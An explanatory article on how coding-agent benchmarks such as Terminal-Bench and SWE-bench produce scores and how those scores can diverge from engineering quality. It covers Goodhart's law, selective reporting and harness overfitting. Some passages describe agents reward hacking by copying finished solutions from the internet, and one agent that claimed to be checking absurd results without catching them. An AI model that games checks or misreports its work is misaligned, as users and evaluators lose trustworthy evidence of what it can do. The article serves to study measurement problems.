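# Proxy metrics in coding-agent benchmarks: how Terminal-Bench and similar scores can diverge from engineering quality

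## How a coding-agent benchmark produces a score

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs code on a computer, usually with little human help. It consists of a language model and a harness (also called a scaffold), the software around the model that supplies tools, controls what the model reads and determines when to retry or stop. A coding-agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with automatic checks. Someone runs the agent on every task, the checks accept or reject each result, and the agent's score is the share of results accepted.

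Terminal-Bench is one of the most widely used coding-agent benchmarks. Stanford University and the Laude Institute lead the project, and outside developers contribute many of the tasks. Every task takes place in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. People treat a high score as a sign that an agent does good engineering work, which is much harder to measure directly. How reliable that sign is depends on how the benchmark produces the score.

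### One task from start to finish

Terminal-Bench's *Tutorial*, a guide for prospective task contributors, gives a deliberately simple example. The agent has to make an SSH key pair, two files (one secret, one public) that let a person log in to another computer without typing a password there. The two-sentence instruction specifies the file for each key and requires that the keys have no password protection.

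The agent works inside a container, an isolated Linux system that Docker builds from a file of instructions. Every agent therefore starts with the same files and installed programs. In this example, the instructions install the program that generates keys in advance. The team says it would normally avoid this because it makes the task easier.

The task's author also writes a reference solution, a script that completes the task. For the key pair, the script is a single command. It shows that the task is solvable, but an agent can solve it another way. Snorkel AI, a data company that contributes to Terminal-Bench, describes two automatic checks for tasks of this type. The reference solution must score 1.0, and doing nothing must score 0.0.

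The benchmark then runs its tests, which act as the verifier, the part that decides whether an attempt passed. In the key-pair example, one test checks that both files exist, and the other checks that only the owner can read the secret file while anyone can read the public one. The agent cannot read these tests as it works because the benchmark's software copies them into the container after the agent has finished, as Terminal-Bench's *Tasks* explains. Since version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench team has run the tests in a second container and moved only the agent's output files into it.

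A settings file sets the time limits and can also cap processors and memory. The first version of the benchmark gave an agent three minutes and the tests thirty seconds by default, and task authors could change both. A sample file from Harbor, the software that now runs the benchmark, allows one processor and two gigabytes of memory. An agent with a sound approach can fail if a limit is too tight.

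Real tasks are much harder than the key pair example. The Terminal-Bench team's examples at launch included building the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, from source code. More recent tasks require outputs such as database snapshots, formal mathematical proofs, chip designs and music scores. The parts of a task have stayed much the same, though.

Snorkel AI's overview *Terminal-Bench 2.0* states that the tests check only the final state of the container, not the agent's commands or intermediate steps. This makes sense because programmers solve the same problem in different ways, and a test that required one approach would fail an agent that used another.

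A test covers only what its author thought to check. The two tests for the key pair would accept two empty files with the right permissions, or a password-protected key, even though the instruction forbids one. The team notes that a real task would have more tests, for example of the file format. A wrong solution that the verifier accepts is a false pass. A false failure occurs when the verifier rejects a valid solution, as it would here if the tests required a certain key length that the instruction never mentioned.

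### From trials to a pass rate

A trial is one attempt by one agent at one task. Harbor's *Overview* describes how a trial runs. The software starts the container, and the agent issues commands and reads their output until it stops or runs out of time. The verifier then runs the tests and writes a number, called the reward, to a file. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The software also stores the trajectory, the full record of what the agent did and saw, but the tests do not grade it.

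A language model can behave differently each time it attempts the same task, so the result of a single trial would depend a lot on luck. The official command in *Run*, Terminal-Bench's instructions for version 4.1, sets five trials per task. The score is the pass rate, which is the share of trials that the verifier accepts, averaged over the tasks.

Suppose a benchmark has three tasks and two agents try each of them five times.

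| Task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Create a key pair | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Repair a broken build | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Speed up a database query | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Pass rate | 53% | 53% |

Agent A's average is (1.0 + 0.6 + 0) ÷ 3, and agent B's is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4) ÷ 3. Both come to 53%, yet the agents would be quite different to work with. Agent A creates key pairs in every trial but never completes the database query, while agent B solves each task in some trials but not all. How the benchmark combines trials determines whether it favors consistency or occasional success. If it counted only tasks that an agent solved in all five trials, A would score 33% and B would score zero. If one success in five were enough, A would score 67% and B 100%.

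Version 4.0 has 66 tasks. Running each task five times gives 330 trials, so one more pass raises the score by about 0.3 percentage points. Leaderboards usually print a margin of error of two to four points next to each score.

Each row of the leaderboard names a harness and a model, because changing either one can change the result. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness, and 78.2% in Terminus 2, a plain harness that the benchmark's team built so that different models could compete on similar terms. At each step in Terminus 2, the model receives the current terminal output and replies with an analysis, a plan, the keystrokes to send and a note on whether the task is complete (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026, *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*). Terminus 2 has no special tools for searching or editing files.

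A model can score higher in another harness than in the one its own company makes. Gemini 3 Pro scores 66.3% in Google's own Gemini CLI and 74.4% in Terminus 2. That eight-point gap is wider than many gaps between competing models, and it makes rankings of models alone harder to interpret. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes Terminal-Bench scores, lists only the best agent for each model version, so neighbouring models on its leaderboard may have run in different harnesses.

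### The SWE-bench family

The other scores that developers quote most often come from SWE-bench and its descendants. Carlos Jimenez and colleagues introduced SWE-bench in 2023, with 2,294 problems from twelve open-source Python projects. For each problem, the agent gets a real bug report or feature request and a copy of the project's code from before the project's developers dealt with it, and has to change the code. The benchmark grades the change with the tests that came with the developers' own fix. Tests that failed before the fix must now pass, and tests that already passed must keep passing. SWE-bench Verified, from 2024, is a subset of 500 problems that human programmers screened for OpenAI. The tasks are closer to daily software work than many in Terminal-Bench, but the developers wrote the tests to check their own fix, not to grade other people's. The score is still a pass rate.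 Pi and colleagues converted SWE-bench Verified to the Terminal-Bench format, and the model DeepSeek-V3.2, working in Terminus 2, passed 52.4% of it.

### Terminal-Bench from 1.0 to 4.1

A Terminal-Bench score means little without its version number. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* gives the benchmark's history up to August 2026. The *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* results page from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, describes the update that followed.

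| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder tasks with closer checking |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New and harder tasks in seven domains |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | Removal of eight tasks, repairs to about 20, longer time limits |
| 4.1 | After August 2026 | 66 | Same tasks, updated verifiers |

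The first version of Terminal-Bench appeared on 19 May 2025. Five weeks later, Warp's terminal agent took first place with 52%, according to Terminal-Bench's *News*. Agents were improving quickly, and some of the tasks had proved unreliable. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) mentions one that involved downloading a YouTube video. YouTube kept changing its defences against bots, so a solution that worked one day could fail the next. Version 2.0 dropped that task. Its developers intended the best models to score below 50%, but the top submission eventually reached 84.7%.

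Six months later, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which repaired nearly a third of the tasks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found that, across 19 agents, the repairs raised scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking. GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI has the highest score on version 2.1, at 87.4%, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*.

Scores fell again in version 3.0. Among Anthropic's models, Fable 5 fell from 83.8% on version 2.1 to 33.8% on 3.0, and Opus 4.8 fell from 78.9% to 21.1%. The scores dropped because the tasks were harder, not because the models had become worse. The older tasks had become too easy to separate the two models, and the gap between them grew from about five points to nearly thirteen on the harder set.

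Scores can also rise while the model stays the same. In version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team gave every task an eight-hour limit, repaired faulty tasks and removed others, including two that all the latest models solved every time. Fable 5 in the Claude Code harness then scored 44.5%, almost eleven points above its result on 3.0. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex gained only about three points, from 34.4% to 37.3%. A reader who saw only Fable 5's two scores might think the model had improved.

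Users can now tell from the version numbers which results they can compare. When the first digit changes, the tasks or the agent's working conditions have changed, and everyone must rerun the trials. A change in the second digit means new verifiers, so the team can regrade stored results. A change in the third digit affects only details such as documentation, so old scores stand. Shaw (2026), in *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, therefore advises companies to cite the exact version when they publish a result.

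In Snorkel AI's list for version 4.1, Copilot Fusion leads with 71.2%, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, both at 65.8%. For version 4.0, the order depends on who ran the test. Snorkel AI lists Opus 5.5 first with 64.8% and Kimi K3.1 Pro third with 60.9%, but in Artificial Analysis' own runs, Kimi K3.1 Pro comes first with 67.2%. Kimi K3.1 Pro's two scores differ by about six points on the same tasks, perhaps because the runs used different harnesses or settings.

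### What the score stands for

A pass rate is a proxy metric, a quantity people measure because what they care about is hard to measure. A manager who wants dependable software, for instance, may count the bugs customers report each month. The count is useful, but it also falls when customers stop reporting bugs they find.

A test has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures. If every error message in a debugging benchmark named the faulty line, agents could score very well without being able to track down a bug. *TerminalWorld* (2026) questions the construct validity of earlier terminal benchmarks on the grounds that their tasks often differ from developers' everyday work, so a high score may be a poor guide to how well an agent does that work. The paper introduces a competing benchmark, which gives its designers an interest in finding such a gap, but the objection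 is reasonable. Writing a formal proof and restarting a stuck server are both terminal tasks, and skill at one doesn't necessarily imply skill at the other.

A proxy can also get worse through use. The simple form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. An example is test coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests execute. If a company pays bonuses for coverage, its staff can raise it by writing tests that run every line but check nothing, which makes the software no safer. This can happen without anyone cheating, so even honest benchmark users have reason to worry about it.

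The Terminal-Bench team distinguishes between reward hacking by models and cheating by submitters. Reward hacking occurs when a model passes a task through a loophole, without showing the ability the task was meant to test. The most common example is an agent copying a finished solution from the internet. Submitter cheating occurs when the people who enter an agent change the benchmark's conditions in their favour or give the agent information about particular tasks, for example by storing the solutions in its program. The team sets the reward for a hacked trial to zero and removes the whole submission for cheating.

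Contamination means that the benchmark's answers reach the model, either in its training data or while the test runs. A model may have been trained on a public code repository that contains the reference solution and may reproduce it in the test, even if nobody intended this. Terminal-Bench's website carries a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that marks the page as one developers should keep out of their training data, but it works only if they look for it and comply. Looking up an answer during a trial is both contamination and reward hacking.

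Even when an agent passes a sound task without cheating, the result leaves out much of what engineers mean by quality. *Terminal Agents*, a survey of the field by Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), concludes that current evaluations concentrate on final outcomes and only unevenly cover how an agent worked, how it recovered from mistakes and whether it kept side effects under control.

Maintainability, the ease with which other people can read and change the code, is perhaps the most obvious omission. An agent may fix a bug by copying the same forty lines into six files. The tests would pass, but the next programmer to change those lines would have to update all six copies. Good engineers also change only what a request requires. In the key-pair task, an agent could delete everything in the folder before creating the new files and still pass, though on a real computer this would destroy the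 user's existing keys.

A related problem is regression, where a change makes one thing work but breaks another that worked before. SWE-bench reruns older tests to catch regressions, but it can catch only those that the tests cover. Consistency also matters because a user who assigns a task once gets the result of one attempt, not the average of five. Agents A and B had the same pass rate, but only A had a task that users could safely leave to it.

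Finally, engineers are expected to report honestly on their work, including what went wrong. When Terminal-Bench launched, its team described an agent that had to fit two peaks in a spectrum of light. The agent misread the units and produced absurd values, such as peaks with negative height. It said it was checking whether the results made sense, but it missed the problem. A test can reject the numbers, but an agent that submitted the same numbers and admitted its doubts would also have scored zero.

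## Who uses the scores, and what they gain from a high one

A pass rate is easy to put in an announcement, though it leaves out a great deal. Companies that train models quote it at launch, and companies that sell harnesses use it to attract customers. Buyers use it to compare tools, and AI laboratories rely on similar measurements when deciding whether a model is safe to release. What these groups stand to gain affects how much effort goes into the score and which results the public sees.

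### Model developers and harness companies

According to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), AI companies now present their results mainly in press releases and blog posts, which have replaced peer-reviewed papers as the place where people compare models. Each company chooses which results to show. The 139 model releases in the paper's dataset, made by 11 companies in 2025, highlighted 231 benchmarks. With so many benchmarks available, a reader can't easily tell which results a company left out.

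Four days after Terminal-Bench launched in May 2025, its team announced that Anthropic had featured the benchmark in the Claude 4 release, with a record score. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used the headline tables of five model releases to decide which benchmarks to audit, because developers rely on those results as evidence of capability.

A company that sells only a harness has a harder time showing that its product adds something, because its competitors can often use the same models. A first place like Warp's in June 2025 gives it a short way to show this. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes the leaderboard as "a source of credibility" for developers whose agents do well.

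Factory sells a harness called Droid, and its product documentation includes a table of Terminal Bench scores from December 2025. The table puts Droid first with 63.1%, ahead of OpenAI's Codex CLI with 60.4% and Warp with 59.1%, but doesn't specify the benchmark's version or the models used in the harnesses. Factory tells customers that the benchmark scores tasks on "correctness, efficiency, and code quality", although the leaderboard score is a pass rate with no separate marks for efficiency or code quality. A customer could easily take Droid's first place as evidence of cleaner code.

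### Buyers and release decisions

Public scores are useful to buyers because they can't try every tool. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares AI capability to what economists call a credence good, something whose quality the customer can't readily judge. With a car repair, for example, the driver knows that the car starts but not whether the mechanic replaced the right part.

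It is less clear how much public scores influence purchases. In the case studies in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), engineers chose a model by testing the most powerful ones available on their own application, and 17 of the 20 deployed agents relied on proprietary frontier models. A leaderboard may therefore help a product get shortlisted without settling the choice. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) gives buyers a reason for this caution. It found differences between every pair of benchmarks in its analysis of 2,487 Python tasks from five collections, and it recommends that teams compare a benchmark's tasks with the changes they have made to their own software.

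A buyer's own tests can mislead too. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reports on an August 2026 VentureBeat survey of 140 people. Among respondents whose organisations test AI before deployment, 61% had in the past year seen at least one agent or AI feature pass internal tests and then cause a failure that customers noticed. This figure counts a company with one bad release out of two hundred the same as a company with ten, so it doesn't show how often releases fail. The respondents were also self-selected VentureBeat readers and panel members. Still, the result suggests a test can miss important problems even when the people who wrote it know the product well.

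The same survey asked companies that use autonomous agents whether they let them make some changes to live systems based only on automated tests. In August, 56% already did or were working towards it within a year, down from 75% in July. The two surveys had different respondents, which may explain some of the drop. At companies that allow this, faulty code that passes the tests can reach customers before anyone has looked at it.

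AI laboratories also use evaluations to decide whether to release a model. Dave and colleagues note that developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have tied deployment decisions to capability thresholds. For example, a company might decide that a model able to carry out a serious cyberattack needs stronger safeguards before release. This can reverse the usual incentive to score high, because a high score may mean extra work or a delayed launch. A company in a hurry could benefit from a poor harness or a short time limit that makes the model look less capable.

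Governments also have an interest in the scores. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act calls for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks". The paper reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that very few tested capability rigorously.

### Why effort goes into the score

Benchmarks appeal to developers partly because they are cheap to run. Snorkel AI's Terminal-Bench 3.0 page lists costs of $4,000 to $6,500 for running each of three leading models through the benchmark, which is very little for a company that trains models. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre observe that developers see benchmarks as cheap and quick, and may run them regularly during development. A team can find out within a week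 whether a change raised the score.

Maintainability takes much longer to measure. Someone has to return to the code months later, try to change it, and compare the effort with what other code would have required. Measuring reliability requires many runs or a long period of real use. Neither measurement produces a standard figure that a company can publish beside a competitor's.

Economists studied this kind of problem before coding agents existed. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked what happens when an employer can measure only some of a worker's duties. In one of their examples, a factory pays by the piece but can't easily judge quality, so workers may produce more goods of lower quality. Another example is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect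 curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

In a simplified version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker puts effort *m* into a measured task and *u* into an unmeasured one. The worker earns a fixed wage plus a bonus *b* for each unit of *m*, while the strain of the work depends only on the total, *m* + *u*. Moving a unit of effort from the unmeasured task to the measured one therefore adds no strain and earns an extra *b*. Raising the bonus makes the worker try harder, but only at the measured task. They show that a fixed wage with no bonus can be the better contract, even when the employer can measure part of the job well.

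A harness company with ten weeks of engineering time could use it to improve retry logic and gain four points on the leaderboard, which customers would see the next day. It could instead make the code its agent writes easier to maintain. That might save customers more money over the following year, but the company would struggle to prove it, and a competitor that had done no such work could also advertise "maintainable code".

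Measuring code quality as well would help, but other unmeasured work might then suffer. In the factory example, if the employer finds a way to guarantee quality, workers on piece rates may start to neglect the machines. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest separating the duties, so that one person does the easily measured work and another does the rest. An AI company could similarly give responsibility for reliability to a team whose success doesn't depend on the leaderboard.

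The argument assumes that the two tasks compete for the same effort, but with AI they often don't. A model that reasons better may pass more tests and also write clearer code, and a company trying to raise its score would then improve both. The tasks compete more when a team spends its time on changes that help only with the benchmark, such as tuning a harness to the benchmark's time limits.

Dave and colleagues built a simulation of this market, with six AI companies, 51 groups of customers and a series of benchmarks. The companies learned from experience which investments raised their scores. A gap could open between scores and customer satisfaction even though no company was programmed to cheat. But the researchers had given coding and reasoning more weight in the benchmarks than customers gave them, so the gap partly reflects the simulation's setup. They present the simulation as a source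 of hypotheses, and it is best read as an illustration of the multitask argument.

### Choosing which results to publish

A company can also look better without changing its product, by publishing only its good results. A detailed study of this practice covers Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model. Arena is not a coding-agent benchmark, but any leaderboard that allows private attempts can have the same problem.

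In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers, between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025 to identify unreleased models. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten. Arena didn't require developers to publish the scores of these variants, so a company could test many and release the one that did best. The researchers found no academic laboratory doing the same.

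Picking the highest-scoring of many variants raises the expected score even if all the variants are equally good, because each score contains some luck and the highest of ten will usually be a lucky one. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of this effect in its simulation. The gain is about 100 points from ten variants in a summary box, but about 50 points from twenty in the main text.

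The researchers also tried it on the real site, entering two identical copies of a model made by Cohere, an AI company. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data. When that data made up 70% of the training mix, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test with similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The training helped little on other tasks.

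Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. The study grew out of their noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models to voters less often than proprietary models. The paper discloses both facts, and Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, called it "quite a salty paper" when he pointed out the passage.

Arena disputed much of the study. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models that year, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. It also called the amount of luck in the researchers' simulation arbitrary. Arena estimated that choosing the best of 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. The scores of the two identical copies also had overlapping margins of error, and ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead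 of human voters.

Arena is right that the identical copies show ordinary noise. A gap of 17 points is unremarkable when each score has a margin of about 20, although a difference of four leaderboard places could still matter for marketing. Fresh votes should also remove most of the advantage that comes from luck, but not the advantage of testing variants that really differ and picking the one voters like best. Arena considers this testing a service because it helps developers find their best model, but that holds only if voters like what users need.

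The rules have since become stricter. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* at first marked scores as provisional only if more than ten models had been tested privately at the same time. By April 2026, under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the score of every anonymously tested model was preliminary until enough people had voted after the model's release. The later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps that rule and includes a public list of retired models. Developers can still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. Arena has not adopted Singh and colleagues' proposals to publish every score and to set a fixed limit on variants, for example three at a time.

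Terminal-Bench gives developers even more freedom in one respect. Its tasks are public, so a company can run its agent privately as often as it can afford and submit only the best run. Five trials per task reduce the role of luck but don't eliminate it.

Disputes over selective reporting have reached coding benchmarks too. Reiter (2025), a computer scientist who blogs about evaluation, reports that Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 model on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter accuses OpenAI of gaming the benchmark, though he accepts that its changes to the set-up might be justified. A different harness can move a score by several points, so the discrepancy alone doesn't prove bad faith, but it does mean that readers couldn't fairly compare OpenAI's number with other companies' results.

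### Who pays for benchmarks and who builds them

Much of the money for running benchmarks comes from the companies whose models they rank. Four model developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and SpaceX AI, gave grants for the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard runs, as did the Laude Institute. Snorkel AI, Scale AI and Turing, which sell data and related services to AI developers, helped find or repair faulty tasks. Data companies gain if laboratories want to improve at the kinds of tasks they know how to write.

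This is a conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that anyone influenced a result. The funders compete with one another, so a favour to one would harm the rest. The team also repairs the benchmark in public, so outsiders can check which complaints it accepted and what it changed. Its sister project for scientific work, Terminal-Bench-Science, promises that "Scientists, not model developers or data vendors, set the bar". That gives people outside the AI industry control over what counts as good work, though they also need someone to pay for the runs.

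A sharper conflict of interest arises when an organization competes on a benchmark it built. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the OpenClaw Foundation, which is behind the OpenClaw harness, launched ShellBench in November 2026 with partners including Hugging Face, Red Hat and UC Berkeley. The benchmark has 100 everyday computer tasks. Of the five harnesses tested, OpenClaw came first with 45.2% and Claude Code last with 42.9%. The ranking favors OpenClaw, but *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) concludes that the choice of harness had little effect and that the choice of model mattered more. A harness maker trying to promote its product would be unlikely to want that as the main finding.

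Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, published its internal benchmark, CursorBench, in March 2026. The tasks come from its own engineers' daily work, and the grading covers code quality as well as correctness. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?*, an essay on the controversy that followed, praises the method but objects that nobody outside Cursor can verify the results. Competitors could train on the tasks if Cursor published them, but customers have to trust the scores it reports as long as the tasks stay private.

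### What a company can lose

A misleading score can also damage the company that benefits from it. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena, which puzzled users because the model they had downloaded didn't seem that good. Meta had entered a different version, customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the contests for public inspection and added the publicly available version to the leaderboard. Meta held its high ranking for a few days, and the episode became a standard example of a misleading leaderboard score.

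Exposure of this kind requires data that outsiders can inspect. Terminal-Bench publishes the data from its leaderboard runs, so anyone can check an agent's trajectories for signs of cheating. The team has removed entries that broke its rules, including one in first place. A start-up that has built its marketing on ranking first could lose a lot if its entry were removed.

Some companies have published results that count against them. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after it found faults in the benchmark, although its own models had done well on it. On Cursor's chart for CursorBench, its own model, Composer 1.5, scores about 48, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scores about 64. Such candour also benefits the company, since customers have more reason to trust a benchmark whose maker doesn't win, and Cursor earns money from its editor whichever company's model a customer picks.

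## What happens when a team optimises the visible score

The dispute over Arena was partly about how much luck adds to a score when a company picks the best of many variants. The same question arises when a team tries many versions of an agent and keeps the one that scores best. The team may also keep changes that help only on the benchmark.

### Choosing the best of many variants

Suppose a team writes several variants of a harness and runs each of them through the benchmark once. For every variant,

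measured score = true ability + error.

True ability here means the average score the variant would reach over a very large number of runs, and the error is the chance difference between one run's score and that average. If the team had picked a variant in advance, its error would be as likely to be negative as positive. Picking the variant with the highest measured score makes a positive error more likely.

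Suppose a team tests twenty equally good variants of its agent, and the errors in their scores are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. (Real benchmarks vary by more or less than this from run to run.) The highest of twenty such scores is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner will therefore look about 1.87 × 1.5 = 2.8 points better than average, although it is no better than the others, and the team could sincerely but wrongly credit the gain to its new retry logic. The false lead would be about 1.7 points with five variants and 3.8 with a hundred.

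Usually the variants do differ a little. If their true abilities also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation *a*, and the errors have standard deviation *e*, then the share of the winner's lead that is real is, on average,

*a*² ÷ (*a*² + *e*²).

When both are 1.5 points, the winner leads the average variant by about four points, and half of that lead is real. Trying variants and keeping the best works in this case, but less well than it seems to. When *a* is 0.5, the winner still leads by about three points, but only a tenth of that lead is real. Teams are probably closer to this second case late in a project, when they have found the big improvements and are comparing small ones.

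The team can easily correct for this kind of luck by running the winner again and reporting only the new result, whose error will be zero on average. But a rerun doesn't correct for the choice of tasks. The 89 tasks in a benchmark are a small sample of terminal work, and a variant may suit them better than it suits other tasks of the same kind. A reminder to check file permissions, for example, will look very useful if permissions cause trouble in four of the 89 tasks. More reruns can't remove this advantage, so the team has to test the winner on held-out tasks, which played no part in choosing it.

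### When score and quality stop moving together

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, a 2018 paper by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes several forms of the law. The winner's luck is an example of the regressional form, named after regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This luck makes the winner look better than it is, but the winner is still, on average, at least as good as the variants it beat.

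In the extremal form, which can do more damage, score and quality rise together in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. Among compilers that people write, for instance, the ones that pass more tests are generally better. But a search through thousands of candidate programs may find one that passes nearly every test because it has stored the answers. No programmer trying to build a compiler would have written that program, so the usual link between passing tests and working properly doesn't apply to it.

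In the causal form, the team changes something that affects the score without affecting the quality the score is supposed to reflect. A stronger model passes more tests, but the team can also raise the score by giving its existing model a hint about the file format the tests expect. The hint doesn't make the agent better at anything else.

Rerunning the benchmark exposes the regressional form because luck doesn't carry over to a new run. It doesn't expose the other two forms, since a program with stored answers will pass every time. Held-out tasks can expose those forms if the same trick doesn't also work on the held-out tasks.

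### Tuning the harness on public tasks

The harness is the easiest part of an agent to change, and researchers have automated the editing. In harness evolution, the model stays the same while an AI agent reads the trajectories from a round of trials, edits the harness's prompts, tools or code, and reruns the benchmark to see whether the edits helped.

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) started with a harness whose only tool ran commands. Ten rounds of optimisation on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, taking about 32 hours, raised GPT-5.4's pass rate from 69.7% to 77.0%. The same model scored 71.9% in OpenAI's Codex. The process learned from these 89 tasks and also picked its best round by the score on them, so the 77.0% probably partly reflects luck and overfitting to those tasks.

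The researchers then used the finished harness on SWE-bench Verified without further tuning. The pass rate rose from 75.2% to 75.6%, which is two more tasks out of 500, though the agent also processed 12% less text. On Terminal-Bench itself, three models from other companies gained between 5.1 and 10.1 points in the new harness. Lin and colleagues conclude that the harness contains general engineering experience. The gains with other models show that it isn't specific to one model, but it could still be specific to the 89 tasks, which were the same for every model. It also seems to fit the settings used during tuning, since the gain shrank from 7.3 points to 2.3 when the researchers set GPT-5.4 to reason less or more than before.

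In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied the same method but held some tasks out for testing. They tuned the harness on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, used ten more to choose the best version, and tested that version on the remaining 34. The average pass rate across three models on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after tuning. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 did not change, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

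The test used only 34 tasks, each run twice, so a single extra pass moves a model's score by about 1.5 points, and the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. Wang and colleagues also allowed five rounds instead of the original study's ten, and switched off a component that looks for ideas in outside sources. Still, a real improvement of seven points would probably have been at least partly visible in the results.

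The researchers also compared harness evolution with repeated attempts. When a model made five attempts at each task and chose the one it thought best, without seeing the tests, the average pass rate rose from 68.2% to 72.3%. Harness evolution under the same conditions gave 67.4%. Harness evolution did much better on computer games with detailed feedback. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 when it could revise its own harness. But it adapted the harness to each game as it played, so the result is little evidence of whether a tuned harness helps on new tasks.

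*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu et al., 2026) split Terminal-Bench 2.0 into 36 development tasks and 53 test tasks. Codex, Claude Code and the paper's own system, Arbor, each had 48 hours to improve a harness and could use the development tasks while doing so.

| System that improved the harness | Pass rate on 36 development tasks | Pass rate on 53 test tasks |
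|---|---|---|
| None (starting harness) | 58.33% | 69.81% |
| Codex | 63.89% (+5.56) | 73.59% (+3.78) |
| Claude Code | 75.00% (+16.67) | 71.70% (+1.89) |
| Arbor | 72.22% (+13.89) | 77.36% (+7.55) |

Claude Code gained six tasks out of 36 in development and one out of 53 in the test. A team that saw only the development scores would have chosen Claude Code's harness, which had the lowest test score of the three improved versions.

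Arbor did best on the test tasks, but those tasks weren't fully held out. During the search, Arbor adopted a change only if it also raised the score on them, which gave it several chances to benefit from luck. With 53 tasks, each worth almost two points, even a few such chances matter. But tuning on one benchmark can evidently help on others. In a cleaner check from the same paper, the researchers tuned a web-research harness on one benchmark, froze it and tried it on two others. Scores rose from 25.5% to 31.5% on the first of those two and from 61% to 69% on the second, although the second pair of scores had an uncertainty of more than six points either way.

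Optimising the score on one benchmark can make an agent worse on another. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes an automatic method that found harnesses that scored higher than hand-built ones on Terminal-Bench 2. In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran that method on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. The agent's score on those tasks rose by 2.0 points, but its score on DeepSWE, a separate benchmark of 113 programming tasks, fell by 4.1 points.

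Some simple arithmetic explains how this happens. Let *p* be the share of trials that the agent already passes, *r* the share of its failures that a change repairs, and *q* the share of its successes that the change breaks. The pass rate then changes by

(1 − *p*) × *r* − *p* × *q*.

The more trials an agent already passes, the more a careless change can break. The agent in this experiment passed 73.2% of DeepSWE trials before tuning, so *r* had to be more than 2.7 times *q* for the change to help. The tuned harness repaired 12.7% of all trials and broke 16.8%.

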